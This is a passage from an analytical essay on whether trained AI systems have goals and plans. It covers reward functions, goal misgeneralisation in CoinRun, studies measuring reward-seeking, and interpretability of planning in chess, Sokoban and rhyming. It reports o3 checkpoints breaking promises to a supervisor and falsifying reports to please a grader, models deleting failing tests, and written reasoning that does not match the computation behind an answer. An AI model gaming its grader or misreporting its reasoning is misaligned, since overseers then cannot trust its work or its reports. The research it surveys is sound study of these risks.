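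### Five things people call the goal

In a case like this, "goal" can refer to any of five things:

- The designers' aim is that the software should work.
- The reward function is the rule that gives 1 for passing all the tests and 0 otherwise.
- The reward received is the number that the rule produces for one particular attempt.
- The value estimate is a prediction, partway through an attempt, of how much reward will follow. DQN contains such estimates. For language models, some developers train a separate network to produce them and discard it afterwards.
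- The goal that explains the model's behaviour is the outcome we have to mention to explain why it does one thing rather than another, including in situations that its training never covered.

A reward function that scores programs by tests may fail to capture the designers' aim, because a program can pass every test and still crash when a customer uses it. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, list the "reward hypothesis" as one of the field's dogmas. It holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising a reward signal. But even if a reward can express any goal, a system trained on that reward may end up with a different goal or none. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, likewise warns that a trained agent may not internalise its reward function as its goal.

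### What a desire does

A desire does three things. It motivates, so someone who wants tea tends to go and get some. It sets a condition for success, which in this case is having tea. And it combines with the person's beliefs. If they learn that the kettle is broken, they heat the water in a pan, and if they hear that the café downstairs is giving tea away, they go there, even if they have never done either before. A reflex such as blinking doesn't adapt like this, because it ties one kind of input to one kind of output.

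The designers' aim ranks outcomes, sets a condition for success and motivates action, but it does so only for the designers. The reward function also ranks outcomes, so it looks like a condition for success, but it is part of the training program and the model doesn't use it to choose actions. The model receives the reward after it acts, so the reward can't have motivated that action. An expectation of reward could have, but that expectation would be a state of the model, whereas the reward itself is not.

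Unlike trained models, animals have reward signals inside them. Paul de Font-Reaulx, a speaker at UMass Amherst's *The First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium*, argues that these signals are evidence about a more basic kind of value, which our minds represent and try to increase. He compares them to perceptual signals, which give us evidence about other properties of things. If he is right, even animals don't pursue the reward signals themselves.

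Value estimates come closest to being desires, since in DQN they directly determine what the system does. But an estimate is a prediction, and training changes it when it turns out wrong, so in this respect it is more like a belief. Value estimates also make the system slow to respond to new information. The system described earlier learned to prefer a key, valued at 9, to a coin, valued at 1, because the key opens a room with a chest. If the chest were emptied, a person who wanted treasure would stop choosing the key after seeing the empty chest once. The system would open the chest six times before switching to the coin, assuming that it learns at the same rate as before and always takes the option with the higher value.

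That leaves the goal that explains the model's behaviour. An interpretationist accepts that the model has this goal if ascribing it predicts the model's behaviour well enough. A realist also requires an internal state that does the three jobs.

### Gaining reward without aiming at it

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022) that we shouldn't assume a trained system seeks reward. His argument starts from what reward does during training. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each weight $\theta$ changes as follows:

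$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, r\, \frac{\partial}{\partial \theta} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $a$ is the action that the system took in state $s$, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that its policy gave to that action, $r$ is the reward and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Reward enters the update only as a multiplier, so the larger it is, the more the update raises the probability of $a$ in state $s$.

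A policy with a single weight $\theta$ might turn right at a fork with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, which is 50% if $\theta$ starts at 0. If the system turns right and receives a reward of 1, then with $\alpha$ set to 1 the weight rises to 0.5 and the probability to 62%. A second reward raises the probability to 71%, and eventually the system nearly always turns right. It now collects reward reliably, but it contains only a tendency to turn right, with no representation of reward or even of what is on the right.

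Larger networks can represent much more, but the update still strengthens whatever led to the rewarded action. If a network detected a coin and moved towards it, training strengthens both steps. Training strengthens reasoning about reward only if the network already does some and that reasoning helps produce rewarded actions. *Physics of RL*, a blog post about how training selects ways of reasoning, describes the extreme case of a system that memorises a table of good actions for every training environment.

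Philosophers have long made a similar point against the claim that people only ever want pleasure. Someone may have started drinking tea regularly because they enjoyed it, but it doesn't follow that they want the enjoyment and not the tea. Turner's argument shows that a system can gain reward without pursuing it, but leaves open whether some systems do pursue it.

### The coin at the end of the level

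The standard example of a system that learned something other than what its designers rewarded comes from the video game CoinRun. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case. The agent was rewarded for reaching a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to that end rather than to collect the coin. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in experiments published in 2022, the agent tended to run past it to the end. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system stays competent in new surroundings but pursues something its training didn't reward.

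The reward function rewarded exactly what the designers wanted, so it wasn't at fault here. But in the training levels, getting the coin and getting to the end earned the same reward, so something else about the system or its surroundings must have determined which one the agent learned to pursue. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in over 100 ways, on one or more tasks in sequence, and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features drive generalisation. In CoinRun, the end of the level may have been easier for the network to detect than a small coin.

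Moving the coin in CoinRun gave good evidence that the agent didn't have the goal of reaching the coin, but only weak evidence that it had a different goal. Running right and jumping over obstacles could be a set of reflexes, like those of a robot that follows light, even though people often describe the agent as having learned the wrong goal. One could test this with a level that has a wall on the right, where the only route to the end begins by going left. An agent that turned round and took this route would behave as if it wanted to reach the end, while one that kept running into the wall would seem to have only a tendency to run right.

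The CoinRun agent was also poorly placed to seek reward itself, because the game screen it saw didn't show that a training program was scoring it. A language model, by contrast, has usually learned from its training text what tests, graders and rewards are.

### Why a capable model might seek reward

Højmark and colleagues define a reward-seeker as a model that represents its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. They expect reinforcement learning to encourage reward-seeking because tracking the grader works under almost any reward function, while a habit such as running to the right works only in some environments.

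Reward-seeking would also be unusually hard to train away. Developers can correct the CoinRun agent by moving the coin around during training, because then running to the end no longer earns the reward. A similar change would not correct a model that accurately anticipates its grader, because the grader's judgment determines the reward even where it differs from the designers' aim. In those cases, a model that follows the grader earns more reward than one that follows the designers' aim.

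Whether a model starts to seek reward in the first place depends on competition with other ways of doing well. *Physics of RL* extends the classic equation for selection, which in its simplest form is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p}{1-p} = s_R - s_L$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts in which the model reasons about reward, $s_R$ is the average reward on those attempts and $s_L$ is the average reward on the rest. Suppose $p$ starts at 1%, and the model succeeds on 60% of the attempts in which it reasons about reward and 50% of the others. If this advantage stays the same, the share reaches a half after $\log 99 / 0.1$, or about 46, units of training. But if the model meanwhile learns to do the task equally well without thinking about reward, the advantage disappears and the reasoning stops spreading.

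Training on more varied tasks could change the result. Suppose the model trains on ten kinds of task at once, and any increase in reasoning about reward on one kind carries over fully to the others. The share then reaches a half in less than 5 units, while skills useful for only one kind of task improve no faster than before. *Physics of RL* therefore proposes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, as long as reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the direct skills.

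These conditions may not hold. The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic. One is that when a model gets better at doing a task directly, it gets no better at doing the task by reasoning about reward. One commenter pointed out that reasoning about reward may not be worth learning if it only adds a step to skills that the model needs anyway. The same commenter noted that arithmetic, like reasoning about reward, is useful in many environments. Varied training might therefore favour general skills that have nothing to do with reward.

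In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues develop Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for quantifying which training pressures make a model's traits more or less common. They report testing it on several models and training setups. The framework bears on which traits a model is likely to end up with, but whether a trait is a goal or just a habit is a separate question, since both can spread because they bring reward.

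Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that would do as well as possible in training, and argues that it has no special status among them. Redwood Research considers it "far from certain" that any of these motivations will arise. Developers can make them less likely by telling a model during training that a shortcut is acceptable. A model that wants to do what developers ask can then take the shortcut and earn as much reward as a model with one of these motivations.

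### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If a model is trying to please its grader, its behaviour should change when its beliefs about the grader change. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI used this to measure reward-seeking. They trained models further on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers. The documents described a world in which the grader prefers, for example, double quotation marks in code. They didn't describe AI systems acting on this preference, since a model might have imitated them. The researchers didn't state the grader's preferences in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve the prompt, or recognise a test and do what it thought the testers wanted.

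A model that learns of the grader's preference might still infer that users share it, and use double quotation marks to please the users. To rule this out, the researchers trained two copies of each model on opposite conflicts. In one copy's documents the grader prefers double quotation marks and users prefer single ones, and in the other's it is the reverse. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rates at which the two copies then use double quotation marks, the measure is

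$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. The researchers also tested two other choices of coding style, and had the grader conflict with OpenAI's leadership and European Union (EU) law as well as with users.

To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or the leadership. The measure mostly identified whom each version had been trained to please. But on three of four evaluations, the version trained to please users sided slightly with the grader. They think this version hadn't learned its preference very well, and the original model already leaned towards the grader. This explanation is plausible, but it means we should trust comparisons between models more than any single score.

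The main comparison was between four checkpoints, or saved stages, of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, from a run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader, whichever authority it was set against. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between users, the leadership and EU law, which suggests that the later checkpoints hadn't just become more responsive to invented documents in general. The shift toward the grader was clear on short programming problems, but results were mixed on longer, more realistic ones.

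The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test, a model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, then discovers it can't finish its task without the tool. One copy of the model had learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The last column is based on the two copies' results.

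| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Odds of breaking it multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

One copy of the late checkpoint read documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task, and it broke the promise about as often as the checkpoint had before reading any documents. Most of the difference between the copies came from the other one, which became honest even though it had learned that the leadership wanted the task done. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model was under pressure to falsify reports.

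Training a model to cheat on tests had an even larger effect in some cases. Højmark and colleagues measured how much more often models wrote code in a certain style when they believed the grader preferred it. The difference was 33 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, a model from Moonshot AI, training to cheat raised the difference only from 2 points to 15.

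In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, LessWrong forum user vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after training on rewards that a program can check. The effect did not appear. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so this casts little doubt on the o3 result, but it counts against the idea that such training always produces reward-seeking.

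### A goal, or a habit of deferring to graders?

This is a much better test of desire than moving the coin, because it changes a belief and checks whether behaviour changes to suit it. The late o3 checkpoint responded appropriately to beliefs about subjects as different as quotation marks and promises, which would be surprising if its behaviour were a reflex. One of its transcripts has the form of a practical argument. The model recalled that the leadership objects to broken commitments and considered admitting that it couldn't finish. It then reasoned that the grader would run tests, which would fail, so it made the promise and broke it.

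Højmark and colleagues picked that transcript because it was striking, and they warn that a model's written reasoning often doesn't match its actions well. On tests meant to elicit reasoning about graders, two o3 checkpoints wrote such reasoning in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So at least some of these actions came without written reasoning about the grader.

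The tests also required little ingenuity. In the coding tests, the documents described the behaviour that the grader rewards, so the model didn't have to work out how to get the reward. The documents about honesty described situations similar to the one with the promise. A more informative test would be to teach a model that its grader reads only the first file in a folder, and then see whether it puts its best work there. Someone who wanted a good grade would do this without being told to, but a model that had only learned to copy the style a grader prefers would not.

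Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both a model that pursues approval for its own sake and one that pursues it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The difference matters for predicting what the model will do when no grader is present, but the model has a goal in both cases.

### What would count as finding a goal inside a model?

A reward function isn't necessary for a motivational state, because programmers can write the state in directly. Ward mentions belief-desire-intention models, which represent an agent's desires explicitly and select intentions that would satisfy them given its beliefs. Such a program doesn't need to learn from reward. Critics who deny that its stored desires are real would need a reason other than the missing reward function. A reward function isn't sufficient either, because the one-weight policy learned from reward and acquired only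 a tendency to turn right.

So researchers have to look in the model itself. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, a post about how training explores possible motivations, uses "motivations" mainly for high-level features that lie between a model's inputs and the lower-level features that select its tokens. It does not claim that models feel desires. Researchers can use this definition to work out roughly where to look, but beliefs would presumably lie there too, so location alone would not distinguish a motivation from a belief.

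A change in a system's goal is hard to tell apart from a change in how it represents the world, because either can change what the system does. Suppose researchers edit the activations of a CoinRun agent that does collect coins, and it starts running towards a gem. The edit may have made the gem its goal, or it may have made the agent represent the coin as being where the gem is. If the representation changed, anything else the agent does using the coin's position should change too. If only the goal changed, a probe should still find the coin in its true position.

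Evidence from current models has the same ambiguity. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that its model Claude Fable 5 represents environments differently when they are easier to cheat in, and that this difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model's activations away from its representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. This shows that the representation affected what the model did. But a model that wanted a high score would also earn less if it lost track of what the grader checks.

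For a state to work as a desire, changing it would have to change how the model acts on its beliefs but not the beliefs themselves. Suppose the program-repairing model sometimes deletes a test it can't pass, and researchers find a state they can alter so that the model stops doing this but still correctly predicts that deleting the test would earn a reward of 1. If the model also gave up other ways of cheating, including ones it had never tried in training, that would be good evidence that the state had been making it pursue the reward.

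## Do trained models plan their actions?

Planning means choosing an action by representing its later consequences and evaluating them. If two chess players make the same recapture, one out of habit and the other because he has worked out that any other move would lose his queen, only the second is planning. The first player may still want to win, and a system might likewise have a goal but never plan.

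### Habit and foresight at a fork

Reinforcement learning comes in two forms that differ in this respect. A model-free system such as DQN stores a value for each action but keeps no record of what the action leads to. A model-based system learns separately what each action leads to and how much each outcome is worth, and combines the two when it has to choose:

$$\text{value}(a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid a)\, V(s')$$

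Here $P(s' \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to outcome $s'$, and $V(s')$ is what that outcome is worth. Psychologists draw a similar contrast in animals between habitual and goal-directed control. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* uses this contrast to distinguish a demanding kind of goal-directedness in AI systems from a minimal kind.

Psychologists use the devaluation test to find out which kind of control an animal is using. They make a reward worthless and see whether the animal still works for it. Suppose a system has learned that the left branch of a fork leads to food worth 10 and the right branch to food worth 6. Then the food on the left goes bad, and the system learns this away from the fork. A model-based system lowers the value of that food to 0, calculates that going left is now worth 0, and turns right the next time it reaches the fork. A model-free system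 has only the number 10 stored for "left", and it can lower that number only by going left and getting nothing. With a learning rate of 0.2, each such trip lowers the stored value by a fifth.

| Wasted trips to the left | Stored value of left | Stored value of right | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | Left |
| 1 | 8 | 6 | Left |
| 2 | 6.4 | 6 | Left |
| 3 | 5.12 | 6 | Right |

With a learning rate of 0.05, it would take ten wasted trips.

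Two-stage choices can reveal the same difference. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026), a conference abstract, describes tasks in which a first choice affects which options are likely to come next. Suppose going left usually leads to room A and going right usually leads to room B. A system goes right but ends up in room A, where it finds a large reward. A model-free system becomes more likely to go right again, because going right was followed by the reward. A model-based system becomes more likely to go left, because left is the more likely way to reach room A.

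A trained network could pass such tests without planning. If its training had included many spoiled meals, each with a red light above the branch, it might have learned only to avoid red lights. The tests are more informative when the change did not appear in training, and even more so when researchers can also look inside the network.

Some AI systems are known to plan because programmers built planning into them. MuZero, a game-playing program, searches through possible futures using a learned model of the game. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) describes a language-model agent with a similar design. At each step, one model proposes several promising actions, a second model predicts the result of each, and the first model picks the action whose predicted result best serves the task. With five candidate actions, each step takes seven model calls, compared with one for an ordinary agent.

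### Is a planner acting for reasons?

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems which search ahead through a model of their environment exceed the minimum for agency because they act for reasons. In the central step of the argument, which Dung quotes, a model-based system represents which states follow from which actions and how valuable those states are, and uses this information to choose. If the system's goal is to get food, the fact that the left branch leads to good food counts in favour of going left. The system represents this fact and goes left because of it, and Butlin takes this to be acting for a reason. The system must also have learned these connections, since Butlin makes learning a condition of agency.

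Dung objects that Butlin has described only goal-directed control. On the traditional view, a reason for action must involve mental states of the whole agent, such as beliefs and desires. When someone reaches for a cup, her brain also calculates the likely results of different movements. She isn't aware of these calculations and can't reflect on them, and it would be odd to say that she had a reason for bending her elbow at exactly that angle. If calculating outcomes were enough, every such adjustment would be an action for a reason.

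The elbow is a good counterexample, but it depends on a contrast between the calculation and the person's own reason for reaching, which is that she is thirsty. A simple planner has nothing beyond its calculations that could count as its reason, so we can't draw the same contrast. Someone could conclude either that the planner has no reasons or that its calculations are as close to reasons as such a simple system can get.

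Dung makes the disagreement more tractable by borrowing a definition of belief from Newen and Starzak. Under this definition, beliefs must be informational states that are sufficiently separate from motivational states and can combine with various other states of both kinds. They must also have some internal structure, for example by representing objects and their properties, and adjust to new evidence. The planner at the fork partly meets these conditions. When the food on the left branch goes bad, the planner's information about where that branch leads stays the same and combines with the food's new value. But the planner can use that information for little except choosing a branch. Dung thinks it conceivable that some current or near-future model-based systems have beliefs in this sense, though he requires more than belief to call a system an intentional agent.

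*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that intent can exist in model-free systems, which do not plan but respond in the quick, automatic way that psychologists call "system 1". People do many things intentionally without planning them. A driver who brakes for a child means to brake, but has no time to compare possible futures. This is a good reason not to require planning for every intentional action. It is less clear that a system that could never plan would have any intentions, because the driver can plan at other times, such as when deciding tonight to take the train tomorrow.

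### What deciding adds to planning

Michael Bratman's 1987 theory of intention starts from decisions like that one. Once the driver has decided to take the train, she stops weighing it against the car and starts looking up departure times. If a friend suggests an early breakfast, she turns it down if it would make her miss the train. Her intention is a commitment that settles what she will do, raises questions about how to do it, and rules out conflicting options. People need such commitments because they have limited time to think and because their later plans, and other people's, depend on their earlier ones.

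A planner at a fork doesn't need an intention that ends its deliberation. It can repeat the whole calculation at every step, and it may keep heading the same way only because the calculation keeps giving the same result. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* uses this as an objection to Bratman. On its account, planning is the simulation of future outcomes, and the same simulation selects both the end and the means. Deciding to get a drink and deciding how to move one's arm are then the same kind of calculation at different levels of detail, so no separate intention comes first and ends the deliberation.

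This shows that a system can plan without forming intentions in Bratman's sense, but it is weaker as an argument about people. Bratman's agents commit to plans because they can't rerun the full simulation whenever something changes. A reinforcement learner with a large enough problem and a small enough computer would face the same difficulty. Whether trained networks have learned a similar solution is an empirical question, and there is some evidence on it from a puzzle game.

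### Looking ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally combines a neural network with a programmed search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies only the network that proposes moves, without the search. The network takes one position as input and outputs a probability for each legal move, yet it plays very strongly. It might have learned to look ahead internally, or it might rely on a vast number of rules of thumb for recognizing good positions.

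The researchers began with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept 22,500 that Leela's network solved but a smaller, weaker network didn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White mates with a rook on h4. The network keeps a separate set of activations for each square of the board, so the researchers could test whether the activations for h4, where the rook will land two moves later, affect the choice of the knight move.

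The researchers made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, so that the best move was different, and ran the network on the altered board. Then they ran it on the original board again, but replaced the activations for one square with those from the altered board. Replacing the activations for the square of the third move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The average reduction was only 0.55 for the most influential of the other 61 squares, which exclude the first move's square and the altered square.

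Jenner and colleagues also found a part of the network that often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this part to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5. The network uses about 1.5 million such numbers for each position. Other parts follow the moves of particular pieces. In one puzzle, the researchers stopped the rook parts from passing on what a rook on h4 would attack. They did the same for other pieces in other puzzles, and the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. A simple probe also predicted the third move correctly 92% of the time, compared with 15% for probes on a network with random weights.

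These results are strong evidence that the network represents a later move and uses it to choose the present one. They are weaker evidence of evaluation, because the study followed only one line of play and didn't test whether the network compares alternatives. The researchers also chose puzzles that were likely to require looking ahead, many of which involve a sacrifice. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, but that this varies greatly with the position.

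According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), tendencies that the network learned in training can override look-ahead when it chooses a move. Similarly, a human chess player may see that a queen sacrifice wins and still be unwilling to play it. So finding a planning mechanism in a network doesn't establish that the mechanism produced any particular action.

### Plans for pushing boxes

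In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game from reward alone. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries some activations over from one move to the next, but nobody gave it a model of the game or a search procedure.

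Bush and colleagues count a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and the plans influence its actions. To look for plans, they trained probes to predict, for each square of the grid, whether the player would later step onto it and from which direction, and whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. The probes predicted this far better from the network's activations than from the board alone. Their predictions, drawn as arrows on the grid, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

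The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the network took the short route. They added a pattern meaning "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and a pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They then checked whether the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also added random patterns of about the same size.

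| Part of the network changed | Player took the long route | With random patterns | Box took the long route | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| Second layer | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| Third layer | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The plans also improved with time. When Bush and colleagues made the network wait five moves before acting, its predicted routes came closer to the ones it later took. In some levels, it first formed an obvious route that didn't work, then replaced it with a longer one that did. The researchers interpret this as the network evaluating its plans, though at this stage they had seen it only in selected examples.

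*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar network on harder levels. A probe predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. Changing the plan was harder than in the specially built levels, partly because the network resisted pushes that would have left a box stuck against a wall. Attempts to change it redirected the box as intended in 49% of cases on average, and in 83% if the researchers could choose whichever new direction worked best.

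Taufeeque and colleagues also explained why the network sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although it lost 0.1 points for every step. Its plan improved faster during these walks than at other times, and when the researchers forced it to wait six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. Training seems to have favoured circling because it gave the network time to finish its plan before making a push it couldn't undo. But the researchers found no sign that the network compared the values of several complete plans, and concluded, with low confidence, that it probably didn't.

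*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) explains much of the mechanism from the network's weights. Some activations represent moving in a particular direction from a particular square. The network first activates a few squares next to the boxes and targets, then extends these fragments one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase it if it leads nowhere. If two paths for the same box compete, the more strongly activated one suppresses the other. The weights that extend a path encode how each move changes a position, so the network has learned part of a model of the game, even though its training was model-free.

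This is the clearest case of planning that nobody programmed, and it also suggests something like a commitment. Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path activations had carried over from earlier steps, but left whatever the network could work out from the latest board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the remaining activations lowered it by only 10.5%. If the network planned afresh at every move, losing its earlier plans shouldn't have reduced its performance so much. The network can also store a later push for one box while another box is still moving through the same square.

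Bratman's intentions not only persist but also limit what a person will consider next. These experiments don't test whether a plan for one box rules out options for another. The network can also abandon a plan. In the 2024 study, once the researchers stopped forcing it along a poor route, it usually formed a better plan and followed that. Bratman's agents may reconsider too, but they need a reason to do so.

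The network could find a new route if someone moved a wall, but it would do less well on a devaluation test, in which putting boxes on targets suddenly earned no reward. Its weights would still start paths at the targets, because it has no separate record of a target's value that new information could change. It can plan flexibly how to get boxes to the targets, but it would need further training to plan for anything else. It favors short routes because they connect first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. The activations don't weaken along longer paths, as they should if they represented the reward for taking them.

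### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Language models have no board on which to draw a plan, but researchers can look for planning in rhyming poetry, where the last word of a line has to fit an earlier sound. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found activations for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, so it had not waited until the end of the line to look for a rhyme.

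When the researchers suppressed the activations for "rabbit", the model tended to end the line with "habit" instead, and the middle of the line also changed, giving "His hunger was a powerful habit". In 25 other poems, they added activations for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. So the activations affect both the last word and the words leading up to it. The researchers found words selected in advance in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed the others, or the model may not always plan.

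Similar work on other models has led to an apparent disagreement. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, studied 23 open models and call implicit planning "a universal mechanism", present even in models with only a billion weights. They calculated the average difference between a model's activations after lines that rhyme with one word, such as "sick", and after lines that rhyme with another, such as "pain". They then added this difference to the model's activations at a single point near the end of a couplet's first line, and the model usually ended the second line with the new sound. To check that the earlier words of the second line had also adapted, they removed the first line and the final word of the second, and had the model complete what was left. It produced a word with the right sound more often than chance, even though nothing in the remaining text showed that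 the line should rhyme.

But *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, solves the same rhyming task by improvising. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) finds that most open models encode information about the coming rhyme at the line break but don't use it, and keep relying on the last word of the first line.

Where the difference is added explains much of the disagreement. In all of Maar and colleagues' models, adding it at the last word of the first line worked, but adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Changing how a model represents "sick" changes which sound the next line has to match, which is closer to changing the task than to changing a plan for completing it. A model that looked back at "sick" whenever it needed the rhyme sound could respond in the same way without having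 picked any word in advance.

Evidence from question answering avoids part of this problem. A model that answers "an eye" has to produce "an" before "eye", and changing the expected answer to "heart" made "a" more likely. To get the article right, the model must in some way anticipate the noun. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found internal features for words such as "accountant" that lead a model to write "an", and found that this ability grows with model size. But even the larger models they tested seldom planned far ahead when writing rhyming couplets.

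A model that chooses "rabbit" first and builds a line towards it meets part of the definition of planning, because a representation of something later shapes what comes before, and the model shows some sign of choosing between candidates. But the later event is the model's own next few words, whereas the Sokoban network predicts where boxes will end up. People also plan what they are about to say, which alone doesn't show whether they have planned the rest of their day. All these studies used models much weaker than the best now available, so they may underestimate what current models do internally.

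### Does the written plan guide the action?

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they act, and they may do most of their longer planning there. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tried to predict the next eight tokens of a model's written reasoning from its activations at a given moment. Accuracy generally dropped with distance, and predictions reached further ahead only on tasks whose reasoning follows a regular pattern. So on most tasks, the model doesn't seem to form a long chain of reasoning internally before writing it out.

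The reasoning a model writes before answering could still be separate from the computation that produces the answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. Inside the model, one pathway estimated the sum while another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard method of carrying the 1. That explanation was false, but it came after the answer and couldn't have guided it, so the case is weak evidence about reasoning written before an answer.

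Maar and colleagues cite studies in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. The answer was presumably settled, in some form, before the reasoning began. A commenter in a forum discussion, *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, described this as a special case of planning ahead. The model selects a number and then produces steps that lead to it, much as it selects "rabbit" and then produces a line that leads to that word. If so, the model planned the written steps to fit the answer, and it is a mistake to read them as the plan that produced it.

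Whether a model relies on its written reasoning probably depends on how hard the task is. A model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, and some critics have argued that it therefore can't reason properly on its own. Writing out steps gets around this limit, because each new token can build on results already written. People multiply 7 by 8 in their heads and may invent an explanation afterwards, but few can multiply two six-digit numbers without writing anything down. If a model solves a problem that it hasn't memorised and that needs more steps than fit into a single token's calculation, the text is probably helping it reach the answer.

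Written plans are also much easier to test than activations, because anyone can edit them. In the agent that proposes actions and predicts their results, a researcher could swap the predicted results of the best and worst actions. If the agent then chose differently, the predictions would be guiding its choice; if not, it would be choosing on other grounds. The same test works for an ordinary to-do list, as long as the edited plan is one the agent could plausibly have written. Otherwise, the agent might just correct it.

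### Eleven days of programming

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes porting Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. The Zig version had about 535,000 lines. The port is far longer than any line of verse, and its parts have to fit together. It is hard to see how a system could do this without taking account, at each step, of what it had already produced.

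A system can take account of earlier steps without looking ahead. Porting a program comes with an unusual amount of help, because the old program determines what each part of the new one should do, and a compiler and tests can show where something has gone wrong. A system that kept fixing the next error might eventually finish without representing anything beyond that error, much as Pettit's robot sets one bottle upright after another.

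*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) gives a simple example of where such a method fails. One action looks better now but leads to nothing, while another looks worse now but leads to a reward at the next step. A system that judges actions only by how they look now will choose the first, however large the later reward is, while a system that looks one step ahead will choose the second. Rewriting a large program involves choices of this kind. For example, copying the way the old code manages memory might get one file working sooner but cause trouble in every file that depends on it. The success of the whole project suggests that somebody made enough of these choices well, but we can't tell from it how many the engineer made and how many Claude did.

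One could learn more by running a devaluation test in the middle of such a project. Suppose an agent is preparing several files for a feature it will add later in the week, and its user mentions that customers no longer want the feature. If the agent is preparing the files for the sake of the feature, it should abandon them without being told to, except for any that still serve another purpose. If it is only working through a list, it would go on preparing them.

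## Do representations, goals and plans work together in one system?

An agent uses its representations to work out plans that serve its goals, so having all three isn't enough. Suppose a delivery robot has an accurate map of a building, a record of where its parcel should go, and a program that plans routes, but its wheels follow a line painted on the floor. If the line happens to lead to the right office, the robot will deliver the parcel, but its map, goal and plan won't explain how it got there. Or suppose the wheels do follow the planned route, but the planner is still using yesterday's address, so the map guides the plan but the plan doesn't serve the goal.

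List and Pettit's third condition requires an agent to process its representational and motivational states together, which excludes both robots. To check this condition in a trained network, researchers have to study representations, plans and goals in the same system. The Othello experiments examined only the representation of a board, and the rhyming experiments examined only a plan.

### A language model in a maze

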